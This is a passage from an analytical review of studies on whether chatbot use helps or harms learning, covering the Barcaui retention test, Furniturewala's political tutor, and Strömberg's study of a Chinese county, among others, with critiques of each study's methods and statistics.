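Of 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 who failed attention checks, leaving 67. Because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, the fall can't be due to a change in who was in the sample. The dropouts do make it less certain that the result applies to people who would quit such a study halfway.

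Differences in item difficulty are harder to dismiss. Rani and colleagues selected the items at random from a pool of 49, and they don't mention matching difficulty across weeks in their main description of the method. Random selection evens out difficulty on average, but each person saw only two fake items in each unaided round after a dialogue. The pool also contained a limited number of fakes, so a few unusually convincing ones in week 4 could explain some of the fall.

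The item pool also overstated the chatbot's accuracy, because the researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six that it got wrong. Outside the laboratory, someone who defers to a chatbot will sometimes accept a wrong answer, so the 21-point gain would presumably be smaller.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Neither study can show how much people remember weeks after they last used the chatbot for a subject. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), tried to measure this with 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university. Each student had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT however they liked, while the others could use textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search but no AI. About 45 days later, the students took an unannounced test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

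Students who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5 percent right, and the others got 68.5 percent. The difference is large, at 0.68 standard deviations (p = 0.002). In contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI still had a small lead after a week.

The most obvious reason for the disagreement is study time. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and nearly everyone used all of it. Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on the presentation, against 5.8 for the others. If a chatbot makes an hour of study somewhat more productive but leads students to study for about half as long, both results could be right. Barcaui's arrangement is the more realistic one for homework.

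Barcaui also estimated that if both groups had studied for the same time, the gap in test scores would have been 0.65 points on a ten-point scale instead of 1.1. That would mean ChatGPT did some harm beyond shortening study. The estimate should be treated with caution because students reported their own hours and the published figures for those hours are inconsistent. Based on the averages and spreads in the paper, the usual test statistic for the difference in study time should be about 11, but the published value is 4.92. The main result on test scores doesn't have this problem.

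Another difficulty is that each student prepared only one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly. An 11-point gap is about two questions out of 20, and only some of the 20 can have been about a given student's own topic. Students also heard presentations from eight to ten of their peers, and the topics may have overlapped. Even so, it's odd that how a student prepared one topic would make so large a difference to a test on all of them.

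Barcaui says that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the study can't show this because nobody took a test straight after the presentations. The two forgetting curves used to illustrate the claim both start from an assumed score of 100 percent. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten more, or may have learned less to begin with. The second explanation is simpler and fits the offloading cycle.

Only 85 of the 120 students came back for the test, 43 who had used ChatGPT and 42 who hadn't. The similar numbers are reassuring, but different kinds of student could still have stayed away from each group. Barcaui also didn't check whether the students without ChatGPT avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true effect would be larger than the reported one.

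The trial is therefore good evidence that students who are free to use ChatGPT can end up knowing less, though it does little to explain why. Because it involved only one assignment, it also can't show what happens to a student who prepares every presentation this way for three years.

### Growing delegation and felt dependence

For the cycle to continue, unaided work has to feel harder after people have had help. Maier and colleagues measured this by asking people to rate their mental effort after the test. Those who had practised with the plain assistant averaged 7.8 on a nine-point scale, and those who had practised without AI averaged 7.6. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point and a half, so the difference is too small to count as support. However, ten fraction problems may be too few to change anyone's sense of what is hard.

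The evidence that delegation grows is similarly weak. In Rani and colleagues' transcripts, phrases of agreement with the chatbot, such as "you're right", rose from 20.9 percent in week 0 to 28.5 percent in week 4 on their measure, and they read this as a sign of growing reliance. But they had picked items that the chatbot judged correctly, and people have good reason to agree more with a chatbot that is repeatedly right. Participants also didn't question the chatbot any less by the end of the study.

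Longer trials have looked at whether people come to feel they need a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises the largest of them, in which Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent longer with the chatbot reported more emotional dependence, more problematic use, more loneliness and less time with other people.

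These associations were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06. More importantly, the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, so people who were lonely or already inclined to depend on a chatbot may have talked for longer. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, changes over the four weeks could have had other causes, such as the season.

A smaller trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano also describe, did include people who carried on as usual. The researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about their lives and feelings for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used the internet and AI as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, which suggests that someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot, and miss it a little, without feeling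 unable to manage alone.

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether a companion chatbot is especially habit-forming. They randomly assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika, an app designed for companionship, or to play word games such as Wordle, for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They paid bonuses for regular use, then stopped paying and asked people four weeks later whether they had carried on. In each group, 65 people replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22 percent) had kept using the chatbot after the payments stopped, and six were still using it four weeks later. In the games group, 40 (62 percent) had kept playing, and 26 were still playing four weeks later.

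This is useful evidence against the idea that most people get hooked on daily conversation within a few weeks. Word games are a demanding comparison because a new puzzle every day gives people a reason to come back, but 22 percent is modest even without that comparison. Continued use also isn't the same as dependence, since most of the people who kept playing Wordle presumably could have stopped.

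The trial has less bearing on skills, because the researchers chose the chatbot and participants used it for company, with no work to hand over to it. The young adults studied by Milton and colleagues felt dependent on AI much more for getting things done. One had relied on it completely to get through a maths class, and another said that letting it do their schoolwork had reduced how much they learned. Someone who depends on AI for schoolwork might find Replika quite easy to give up.

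## The case that longer conversations help only some users

Most experiments so far compare averages, such as the average scores of people who used a chatbot and people who didn't. If half the users learn something from a conversation and the other half learn nothing, the average gain won't match what either group learned.

People who hold the third position think this happens often, because learning from a chatbot depends on what both the user and the chatbot do. Furniturewala and colleagues call it "an interactional achievement, not a uniform outcome of better explanations". An explanation teaches someone only if they engage with it, for example by noticing that it conflicts with what they already believed.

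Suppose two people ask a chatbot about a president's environmental record, and it explains that critics find the record contradictory. One replies "ok, interesting". The other asks what the contradiction is. The chatbot can then explain what the second person didn't understand, but it can only give the first person another fact. After five turns like this, both have read about the same amount, but only the second has been trying to work anything out.

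Each extra turn is therefore an opportunity, and it helps people more if they use it. If this position is right, d in the earlier equation should be positive for reflectiveness and for political efficacy. Political efficacy could matter because people who believe they can understand politics have a reason to keep asking when an answer confuses them, while those who doubt it may take their confusion as proof that politics isn't for them.

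Research outside politics also suggests that how much people benefit depends a lot on the user. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 real conversations and found active teaching in 67 percent of them, but describes the benefits of that teaching as "unevenly realized". About half of all the conversations ran into friction, and this was often productive, as one would expect if people learn by pursuing whatever doesn't make sense to them.

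*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of chatbot tutoring and concludes that chatbots can teach, depending on how the tutoring works, how engaged the learner is, and what researchers measure and when. The evidence for this is thin. Only ten of the studies measured whether real people learned anything, and just one of those met the review's strict standard for testing transfer or delayed retention. The review also describes a system called Ruffle&Riley, which engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. So engagement may be necessary for learning from a chatbot, but it isn't always enough.

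### A political tutor with 152 users

Furniturewala and colleagues tested the claim about length directly. Their study, published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers 397 conversations by 152 people in the United States and India, about 2.6 each. Of the conversations, 195 were in English about American politics, 110 in Spanish about American politics and 92 in English about Indian politics.

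The researchers randomly assigned participants to an issue, such as crime or unemployment, and to a political party's position on it. Before and after talking freely with the chatbot, participants answered the same questions about the issue and rated their confidence in their understanding.

One sample question, on the Democrats and air quality, is "What aspect of Biden's environmental policy has been deemed contradictory?" The correct answer is his focus on both climate action and fossil fuel independence, and one of the wrong answers is his support for reducing pollution alongside increased plastic production. Another question is when four environmental groups endorsed Biden's re-election, and the correct answer is during a League of Conservation Voters dinner. Someone could know a lot about air pollution and get both wrong, so "knowledge gain" in this study mostly means learning what particular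 news articles reported.

The chatbot had those articles. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, and its prompt told it to:

- use only the articles supplied;
- explain one key concept at a time, in simple language and short sentences;
- ask two open-ended questions about the concepts to come, and nudge anyone who gave a short or vague reply;
- summarise the discussion after five turns and ask whether the user wanted to stop or continue.

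The key concepts were the test questions, and the prompt included an instruction never to show users the list. Furniturewala and colleagues describe the chatbot as a tutor that guided people's reasoning without giving final answers. But the prompt in their appendix contains no instruction to withhold answers, so it is unclear how much users had to work out for themselves.

If a chatbot tutor has the test questions and covers one concept at a time, it gets through more of the test in a longer conversation. Extra turns should therefore help almost everyone a little, including people who only read the messages. If some users still gained nothing from extra turns, that would be quite good evidence for the third position.

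The analysis doesn't include people who answered the questions twice without a conversation in between. Some of the gain could come from seeing the questions beforehand and knowing what to look for, and politically confident people may be better at that too.

### Measuring explanation, engagement and length

The main measure of the chatbot's behaviour is the explanatory ratio, the proportion of its responses devoted to explanation. The appendix defines the study's other main measures but not this one, so another team couldn't calculate it from the paper.

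On the user's side, the researchers counted insight words, such as "think", with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). They also built a broader measure, cognitive engagement, from insight words and five other categories: words about causes ("because"), discrepancies ("should"), tentativeness ("maybe"), certainty ("always") and differentiation ("but"). Factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, supported treating all six as signs of one underlying quality.

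Cognitive engagement is rather hard to interpret because someone who hedges every sentence and someone who is sure of everything can both get a high score. Insight is also part of the score, so insight and engagement overlap.

The researchers counted the number of turns and how often users expressed confusion or asked for clarification, which they call help-seeking. They measured political efficacy with a questionnaire.

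To find out which users gained from longer conversations, the researchers used a multilevel regression, which accounts for several conversations coming from the same person. They started with a model of users' characteristics, such as age, income and ideology, and added eleven features of the chatbot's side of the conversation, including length. Together, these features improved the model's fit to the knowledge results (chi-square = 21.41). The researchers then added an interaction, the d term in the earlier equation, and tested whether the fit improved again.

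### Who gained from longer conversations

Adding an interaction improved the fit in all four cases that Furniturewala and colleagues report. They give every p-value only as below 0.05, but readers can calculate more exact values from the chi-squares.

| Outcome | Interaction | Chi-square | p | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gain | Length × insight | 6.39 | 0.011 | Longer conversations went with larger gains at high insight. The link was weak and not significant at low insight |
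| Knowledge gain | Length × political efficacy | 5.80 | 0.016 | Longer conversations went with larger gains at high efficacy, with no significant link at low efficacy |
| Confidence change | Help-seeking × insight | 6.85 | 0.009 | Help-seeking went with rising confidence at high insight and falling confidence at low insight |
| Confidence change | Help-seeking × political efficacy | 4.44 | 0.035 | Help-seeking went with rising confidence mainly at low efficacy, with no effect at high efficacy |

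High and low here mean one standard deviation above and below the average. The two knowledge results are what the third position predicts, and the researchers were right to test whether the slopes differ from each other.

A chi-square doesn't measure how large the difference is, though, and the written results don't include how many more questions a high-efficacy user got right for each extra turn. The difference could be large enough to matter to a voter, or it could be a fraction of a question over a whole conversation.

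The evidence that the slopes differ at all is also moderate. Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false positive. The strictest common correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, which the insight result for knowledge just meets and the efficacy result doesn't. Furniturewala and colleagues say they had theoretical reasons for pairing length with knowledge and help-seeking with confidence, but they don't mention registering those choices in advance, and they don't report the opposite pairings. If those pairings count as tests too, the threshold for eight tests is about 0.006, and none of the four results meets it. A real effect can fail a correction this harsh, but the failure is a good reason to repeat the study before relying on it.

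Another weakness of the efficacy result is that the model lets people differ in their average gain but lets the slope of length vary only with the traits it includes. If slopes also vary for other reasons, perhaps because some people read faster, the p-value for length × efficacy will tend to be too small.

Efficacy may also be a proxy for another trait, such as education or prior knowledge. The researchers controlled for age, gender, income, country, language and ideology, but their list of controls includes neither of these. Someone who feels able to understand politics may have had more practice reading about it. People also chose when to stop, so the length of the conversations may not have caused the gains.

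### How long a "longer" conversation was

In the United States, users took an average of 5.4 turns in English conversations and 4.7 in Spanish ones. In India, they took an average of 4.5. The chatbot took about one more turn than the user because it opened each conversation.

These averages are close to the point where the chatbot offered to end the conversation, so some of the variation in length must reflect whether people accepted the offer. A "longer" conversation in this study may often be one that someone chose to continue for a few more messages. We can't tell from these results whether the pattern would hold over fifty turns, or in an evening spent discussing an election.

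The total turn counts also don't match the averages. With these averages, 397 conversations should contain roughly 2,000 user turns and 2,400 chatbot turns, but the paper gives totals of 4,286 and 5,154. Since the chatbot took about one more turn than the user in each conversation, the difference between the two totals (868) suggests that they come from a larger set of around 870 conversations. If so, the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 397. Alternatively, the averages may be wrong and users took about 11 turns each. But then the chatbot would have taken two more turns than the user in a typical conversation, which doesn't match the averages for any of the three groups.

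Users wrote short messages, whichever conversations the totals cover. The 4,286 user messages contain 52,081 words, or about 12 words each, while the chatbot's messages averaged about 71. A user who sent five messages of average length would have written about 60 words.

That is very little text to judge how reflective somebody is. LIWC normally reports the percentage of words that fall into a category. In a 60-word conversation, a single "think" raises the insight score from zero to 1.7 percent, so a word or two could determine whether a user counts as reflective.

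### A negative effect described as a benefit

Furniturewala and colleagues also asked how explanations might lead to learning. They tested whether signs of engagement in the user's messages mediated the link between explanation and each outcome, and whether there was also a direct link.

Users whose conversations had a higher explanatory ratio tended to gain more confidence (z = 4.58, where a value beyond about 2 in either direction is statistically significant). Insight words accounted for part of this association (z = 2.06). Removing the direct link between explanation and confidence made the statistical model fit much worse, so explanations were also associated with increased confidence in users who showed no sign of having reflected on them.

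Removing the direct link from explanation to knowledge made almost no difference to the statistical model's fit (p = 0.52). The researchers conclude that explanation affects knowledge entirely through cognitive engagement, which they describe as a way richer explanations contribute to learning.

But as printed, the effect through engagement is negative (z = −2.25), meaning that more explanation was associated with smaller knowledge gains through engagement.

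This effect is the product of two links, so it is negative only when one link is positive and the other negative. For example, using invented figures, a link of −0.3 from explanation to engagement and a link of 0.4 from engagement to knowledge give an effect of −0.12, but so do links of 0.3 and −0.4. According to the written results, explanation significantly predicted engagement, but they omit the direction.

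The third position still stands if explanation went with less engagement, perhaps because a chatbot that lectures leaves the user with little to say. In that case, engaged users still learned more. If engagement went with smaller gains, that counts against the position, but it could still be right if, for example, the people who wrote "because" and "maybe" most often already knew many of the answers and had less left to learn.

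The minus sign could be a misprint, but the overall association between explanation and knowledge gain is also negative (z = −1.64, p = 0.10), so there would have to be two misprints. Someone may instead have scored a variable backwards. If that variable was knowledge gain, and the regressions used the same scores, the findings about length would be backwards too. Nothing else in the paper points to such a mistake, so it seems best to take the numbers as printed. If they are correct, users who received more explanation became more confident, but there is no evidence that they learned more.

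The claim that explanation works "entirely" through engagement is too strong. The overall association between explanation and knowledge isn't clearly different from zero, and failing to detect a direct link doesn't show that there isn't one.

### Which users became more confident

The paper's abstract contradicts its results in another way. In the abstract, which also appears in the conference's online record, Furniturewala and colleagues write that confidence gains "depend on how high-efficacy users experience and resolve uncertainty". But in the results section, they report that help-seeking was associated with greater confidence mainly among low-efficacy users and had no effect among high-efficacy users.

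The results section is more reliable than the abstract here because it reports a specific test (the chi-square of 4.44 in the table). The abstract may name the wrong trait. Its sentence would be roughly right if it were about insight instead of efficacy, since high-insight users did become more confident when they sought help.

The result for low-efficacy users is also plausible. If someone who expects not to understand politics asks what a term means and gets a clear answer, they learn that asking helps. High-efficacy users may have started out so confident that their ratings had little room to rise.

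The correction matters because the abstract suggests that politically confident people benefit in every way. In the published results, longer conversations went with knowledge gains among confident users, while help-seeking went with increased confidence among less confident users. The study doesn't show that less confident users came away feeling informed without having learned anything, because the users who asked for the most help may not be the ones who talked longest.

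### Reflective people or reflective conversations

Furniturewala and colleagues interpret the insight result as evidence about people, using the terms "reflective capacity" and "reflective users". But they inferred this capacity from the insight words in the chat and never tested it.

Participants had 2.6 conversations each on average, so the same person could count as highly reflective when discussing crime and unreflective when discussing air quality. The researchers could check how often this happened by comparing each person's insight scores across conversations, but they don't report doing so. They also don't say whether they used a Spanish word list for the 110 Spanish conversations, where an English list would miss nearly all of the insight words.

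The efficacy result doesn't have this problem, because efficacy came from a questionnaire. It is the better evidence that the effect of length depends on the user, but it is statistically the weaker of the two knowledge results and comes from only 152 people.

Furniturewala and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They measured only short-term changes, so they can't say whether people retained what they learned or behaved differently afterwards. The results may not apply to other political systems or populations, and the Spanish conversations drew on a smaller pool of news sources. Most importantly, they describe their findings as associations, because they didn't experimentally vary how much the chatbot explained or how engaged people were.

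They still suggest that future chatbots might help users reflect where needed, and avoid complexity that is unlikely to help them learn. The first suggestion seems harmless, but the second could do harm if a designer took it to mean that people with low political efficacy should get shorter conversations. The study doesn't show that extra turns are useless to them.

### Giving everyone the same dialogue

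If engaged users learn more because of the kind of dialogue they create, one could try giving everyone that kind of dialogue. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged claims attached to news photographs, including real photographs with false captions. The study randomly assigned them to receive no fact-check, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot followed a five-step script that included comparing the picture with its caption and checking the source. It asked the user a question at each step and gave its verdict only at the end.

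Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the group without a fact-check at telling true claims from false ones, by about 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.023). The links and the written explanation made no clear difference. A week later, when participants judged claims without help, the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared. Its scores had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the group without a fact-check, though this decline could be due to chance (p = 0.090).

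Jaidka and colleagues argue that offering everyone the same procedure wasn't enough, and that what people retain depends on how they engage with the teaching. The experiment supports the first point, showing that a chatbot can ask good questions without leaving people with a skill. But the main analysis doesn't compare more engaged users with less engaged ones, so it can't show that engaged users retained anything. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection judged the claims more accurately, but that doesn't mean they gained more from the chatbot.

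Many participants may also have missed part of the dialogue. The researchers counted people as having used the chatbot if they had at least one exchange with it, and recorded 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, or about 3.4 per conversation. That is too few for most people to have answered a question at all five steps. The small average effect could therefore include a larger benefit for people who finished the dialogue and no benefit for those who left early. Comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether finishing helped, because people who answered five questions about a photograph were probably more careful with captions to begin with.

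## Whether effects build up over months and years

None of the experiments described so far spent more than about two months tracking what people could do unaided, but both sides expect small effects to grow over time. If a chatbot helps a pupil understand fractions, the pupil should get more out of algebra later. A pupil who lets the chatbot do the fractions will find algebra harder to follow, and will have more reason to let the chatbot do that too. Economists use the term dynamic complementarity for the way existing skills make new ones easier to acquire.

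If a chatbot raised a pupil's attainment by 2 percent a month, and each month's gain carried over fully into the next, the pupil would be 27 percent ahead after a year. A loss of 2 percent a month would leave the pupil 22 percent behind.

Effects don't have to compound like this. A gain can fade within weeks, or a pupil can miss the same amount of material every month, so that the total loss grows at a steady rate. All three patterns start with the same small difference, so a single-session trial can't tell them apart. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before their second test, which is also too short, as are the four weeks of the misinformation study.

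### Thirty months in one Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied habitual use among 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the secondary students in a county in central China. The school records cover up to 30 months of teaching, starting in September 2022. They include monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, weekly homework scores, and how long students took to submit an assignment after opening it on the school's online platform. The study also uses results from the provincial entrance exams for senior high school (the Zhongkao) and university (the Gaokao) for students in grades 9 and 12.

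In a survey in late June 2025, students reported when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but around 80 percent had by the time of the survey. They chose general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek for themselves, and used them most often for mathematics and English.

Strömberg and colleagues observed no conversations, so they don't know whether students asked for explanations or answers, or how many turns an exchange lasted. They count someone as a user from the month that person started using a chatbot, whether the person asked one question or pasted in every assignment. The study therefore provides evidence about habitual use but not about conversation length.

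### Comparing changes instead of scores

If stronger students were quicker to take up AI, comparing users with non-users would make AI look better than it is. Comparing users' scores with their own earlier scores would mislead if the exams had become harder since. A difference-in-differences analysis deals with both problems by comparing how much each group's scores changed. The example below uses invented scores, where 100 is the average for students without AI.

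| Group | Month before starting | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who start using AI | 104 | 86 | −18 |
| Students who never use it | 100 | 102 | +2 |

The estimated effect is −18 minus 2, or −20. Looking only at the users would have given −18, and comparing only the two groups' later scores would have given −16.

Students started using AI in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues compared each month's starters separately with students who still hadn't used AI by June 2025, then averaged the results.

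The method assumes that, without AI, the users' scores would have changed by as much as everyone else's. If the users in the example had been losing interest in school and their scores would have fallen by 5 points anyway, the true effect of AI would be −13. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. In this county, over the ten months before students started using AI, their exam scores followed the same path as those of students who never used it, differing by only about 0.2 percent. The two groups also had similar family backgrounds.

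### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were an estimated 18 percent higher than they would have been without it, but their monthly exam scores were an estimated 20 percent lower. Their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. The score changes are percentages of the average score among students without AI, so a student who would have got an average mark of 75 on an exam got 60.

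Scores on the entrance exams fell more slowly. Across all users, they fell by an average of 7 percent on each exam, but many users had started only that school year. Among those who had started at least two years earlier, scores fell by 24 percent on the Zhongkao and 18 percent on the Gaokao.

The two-year figures are less reliable than the monthly ones. Strömberg and colleagues had no earlier results from the same entrance exam, so their baseline was each student's last monthly exam before starting to use AI. Students with two years of use by June 2025 were also unusual, because they must have started by June 2023, when few students in the county used AI and Doubao didn't yet exist. Among students who took up AI, those with the highest initial scores had started two to three months earlier, on average, than those with the lowest.

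### Adding up or compounding

The loss on entrance exams may have taken two years to emerge because those exams cover several years of teaching, rather than because the loss was compounding. Someone who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material before then. On monthly exams, which test what the class has covered recently, the loss grew for about six months and then levelled off, so students weren't learning less and less of each new topic indefinitely.

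Suppose students learn 20 percent less of what they are taught once they start using AI, and the entrance exam gives equal weight to three years of lessons. Their exam scores would then be about 7 percent lower after one year of use, 13 percent lower after two and 20 percent lower after three. The total loss grows even though the effect on each month's learning stays the same.

The losses may also compound somewhat. If they only added up, the loss on an entrance exam shouldn't exceed the loss on monthly exams. Among students with at least two years of use, the entrance exam loss was slightly larger, at 24 percent versus 21 percent in grade 9 and 18 percent versus 14 percent in grade 12. Entrance exams often combine several topics in one problem, so a gap in algebra could also lose a student marks in geometry. But these differences are small, and this group of students is unusual.

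Other results are evidence against compounding. Students who had been using AI for five months lost around 25 percent on monthly exams in early 2023, but only around 16 percent by June 2025. Losses fell in much the same way among students who said they had started in October 2022, even though their time using AI kept growing. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers may have been adapting.

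The first six months provide better evidence of growing delegation than anything from the laboratory, where short experiments could barely test for it. Strömberg and colleagues count students as outsourcing their homework if they finish an assignment in under 50 minutes, because students without AI generally take at least that long. By this measure, 58 percent of users outsourced, rising to 81 percent among those who had used AI for more than five months. Delegation probably grew because students needed time to work out how to get their homework done with a general-purpose chatbot. In the Turkish mathematics trial, the chatbot already had the homework questions, which may be why pupils did worse straight away.

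Growing delegation is only part of the offloading cycle, though, and nobody asked these students whether unaided work had come to feel harder.

### Which students lost most

Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 percent on their monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the losses. But students reported their hours only once, at the end, and some may have used AI more because their marks were falling.

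How students used the time they saved seems to matter more than whether they used AI at all. Some users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment, and they scored about the same on exams as non-users who spent as long. They scored higher than those non-users on homework, so they probably did use AI for it. Their exam scores before they started using AI were about average, so they weren't especially strong students.

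Parents who made these students keep working may also have helped them in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is harmless to anyone who keeps up their study hours. If chatbot explanations made study time more productive and the gains accumulated, these students should also have pulled ahead of the non-users, but they only kept level.

Losses on monthly exams also differed by age, sex, earlier achievement and subject.

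| Group or subject | Change in monthly exam scores after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Lower secondary students | −24% |
| Upper secondary students | −17% |
| Boys | −21.6% |
| Girls | −18.4% |
| Highest third by initial score | −24% |
| Lowest third by initial score | −16% |
| Social sciences | −27% |
| Science and mathematics | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |

Adjusting for the boys' longer hours of use removes most of the gap between boys and girls. Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and used AI more sparingly, which may explain why they lost less.

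The larger loss among high achievers is more surprising, and the evidence for it is mixed. Workplace studies tend to find that AI narrows gaps by helping weaker performers, whereas here the gap narrowed because the strongest students lost the most. Among students with at least two years of use, the highest third lost 18 percent on the entrance exams and the lowest third lost 11 percent. But a separate regression covering all users found no difference between those thirds on the Gaokao, and a difference of only about 2.7 points on the Zhongkao.

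### Objections to the Chinese study

In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) thinks the findings fit research on effort and learning, but lists three weaknesses: students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams.

Teachers write and mark the monthly exams, so they could have changed them as more students took up AI. This concern is the easiest to answer, because the loss was about 23 percent on exams that were the same across the whole county. Outside experts set and mark the entrance exams, with two people scoring each answer without knowing whose it is.

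Self-reported start dates are a bigger problem. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered with each app, but nobody checked that they did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if students had reported starting later than they had, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, and this didn't happen. If students had reported starting too early, their scores would seem to fall gradually, though the full loss would be the same. Errors in the dates could therefore explain some of the six-month build-up.

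This reply doesn't explain the results for the earliest users. Some students reported starting in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, yet Strömberg and colleagues estimate losses of around 25 percent for them by early 2023. If these students had actually started later, their scores shouldn't have fallen so soon. A few may have used older, weaker systems, but those seem unlikely to have done so much damage so quickly. The group is small, and most of the 20 percent estimate comes from later starters, but something other than AI may have lowered the early users' scores.

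Non-users may also be a poor comparison group. By June 2025 only about a fifth of students had never used AI, and avoiding something that most classmates use may be a sign of unusual discipline. It is reassuring that the two groups had similar scores before adoption. Strömberg and colleagues also checked whether non-users did better or worse in classes with more AI users, and found no clear relationship.

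As a further check, they report expanding the comparison group to include students who hadn't yet started. All the estimates and standard errors match the originals to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students should have changed at least one of them, so the check may not have run as intended.

Gabriel Demombynes suggests in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* that something else may have affected students at the same time as they began using AI. Many children in parts of China live apart from parents who have moved away for work, and their achievement drops sharply. If some students turned to AI when their parents left, the effects of the parents' absence would look like effects of AI.

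Strömberg and colleagues reply that large falls almost never happen without AI. Only five non-users' scores dropped by more than 20 percent over six months. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't be the full explanation and probably played a very minor role, though the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

The answer is persuasive if the records are sound, but such stability is surprising. Among nearly 27,000 teenagers, some become seriously ill, lose a parent or stop trying, and one would expect more than five to do much worse at school. The records are also remarkably complete, since the counts in the paper imply that all 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 had results in mathematics, Chinese and English for all 30 months. Strömberg and colleagues may have filled gaps or left out incomplete records, but they mention neither in their description of the data.

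The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a class of a hundred to about eighth from the bottom. Demombynes calls this loss extraordinarily large, and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging a student's marks over seven to nine subjects roughly halves the spread between students, which makes any change look bigger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss is 0.84 standard deviations, which would still be a huge effect for education. They also note that their percentage loss is close to the 17 percent in the Turkish trial. The 1.4 figure, however, uses a spread that includes scores from after students took up AI, when results varied more. Measured against the spread among eventual non-users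 in September 2022, the loss is about two standard deviations.

By the researchers' own estimate, students cut their total study time by only 5 to 6 percent, which makes so large a loss harder to believe. Students spent 42 to 44 hours a week on learning, including 7 to 9 hours on the main homework assignments, and AI saved them a little over two hours a week. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is an especially effective kind of study because it makes students retrieve what they know. They add that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other tasks too, and may learn less in class because they come less prepared.

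These explanations are reasonable, though the study didn't test them. The 5 to 6 percent may also understate the loss of practice, because a student who spends 40 minutes copying answers is hardly studying. If students got nothing from their homework, they would lose between a sixth and a fifth of their study time. That would make a 20 percent fall in scores easier to understand, but the researchers classed only half of the longer-term users as fully outsourcing, based on how quickly they finished.

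A whole county could also miss such a decline. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4 percent by June 2024, because few students used it then, and by 9.9 percent a year later. A teacher usually sees a student's marks in just one subject, where falls of 20 percent are fairly common even without AI.

The direction of the result is credible, since it agrees with randomised experiments in which people who asked for answers did worse when they later worked alone. The size is much less certain, and 20 percent would be an unwise estimate for other schools until independent researchers have examined the records.

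### Word problems and interactive graphs

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses American records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, instead of self-reported dates, and compares two kinds of problem instead of comparing users with non-users. A student can paste a word problem about speeds or mixtures into a chatbot and copy back the answer. This is much harder with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving points on the screen. If chatbots are changing how students work, the change should be larger on word problems.

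The records cover 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27 percent in college courses, 31 percent in high school, and 9 percent in middle school. It did not detectably change in grade 5, where children presumably have less freedom to use chatbots.

Students might have become quicker at word problems. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a college placement test on the same platform, which some students take supervised and others unsupervised. In unsupervised tests, response times for word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems, but they didn't change in supervised tests. This is hard to explain without AI or some other outside help.

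To find out whether students knew less, the researchers looked only at supervised answers to questions that the test assigns at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60 percent of answers were correct before, about 53 percent would be correct afterwards. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. A general decline in mathematics teaching wouldn't produce opposite results in the two settings, but cheating with AI would raise scores only in the unsupervised tests.

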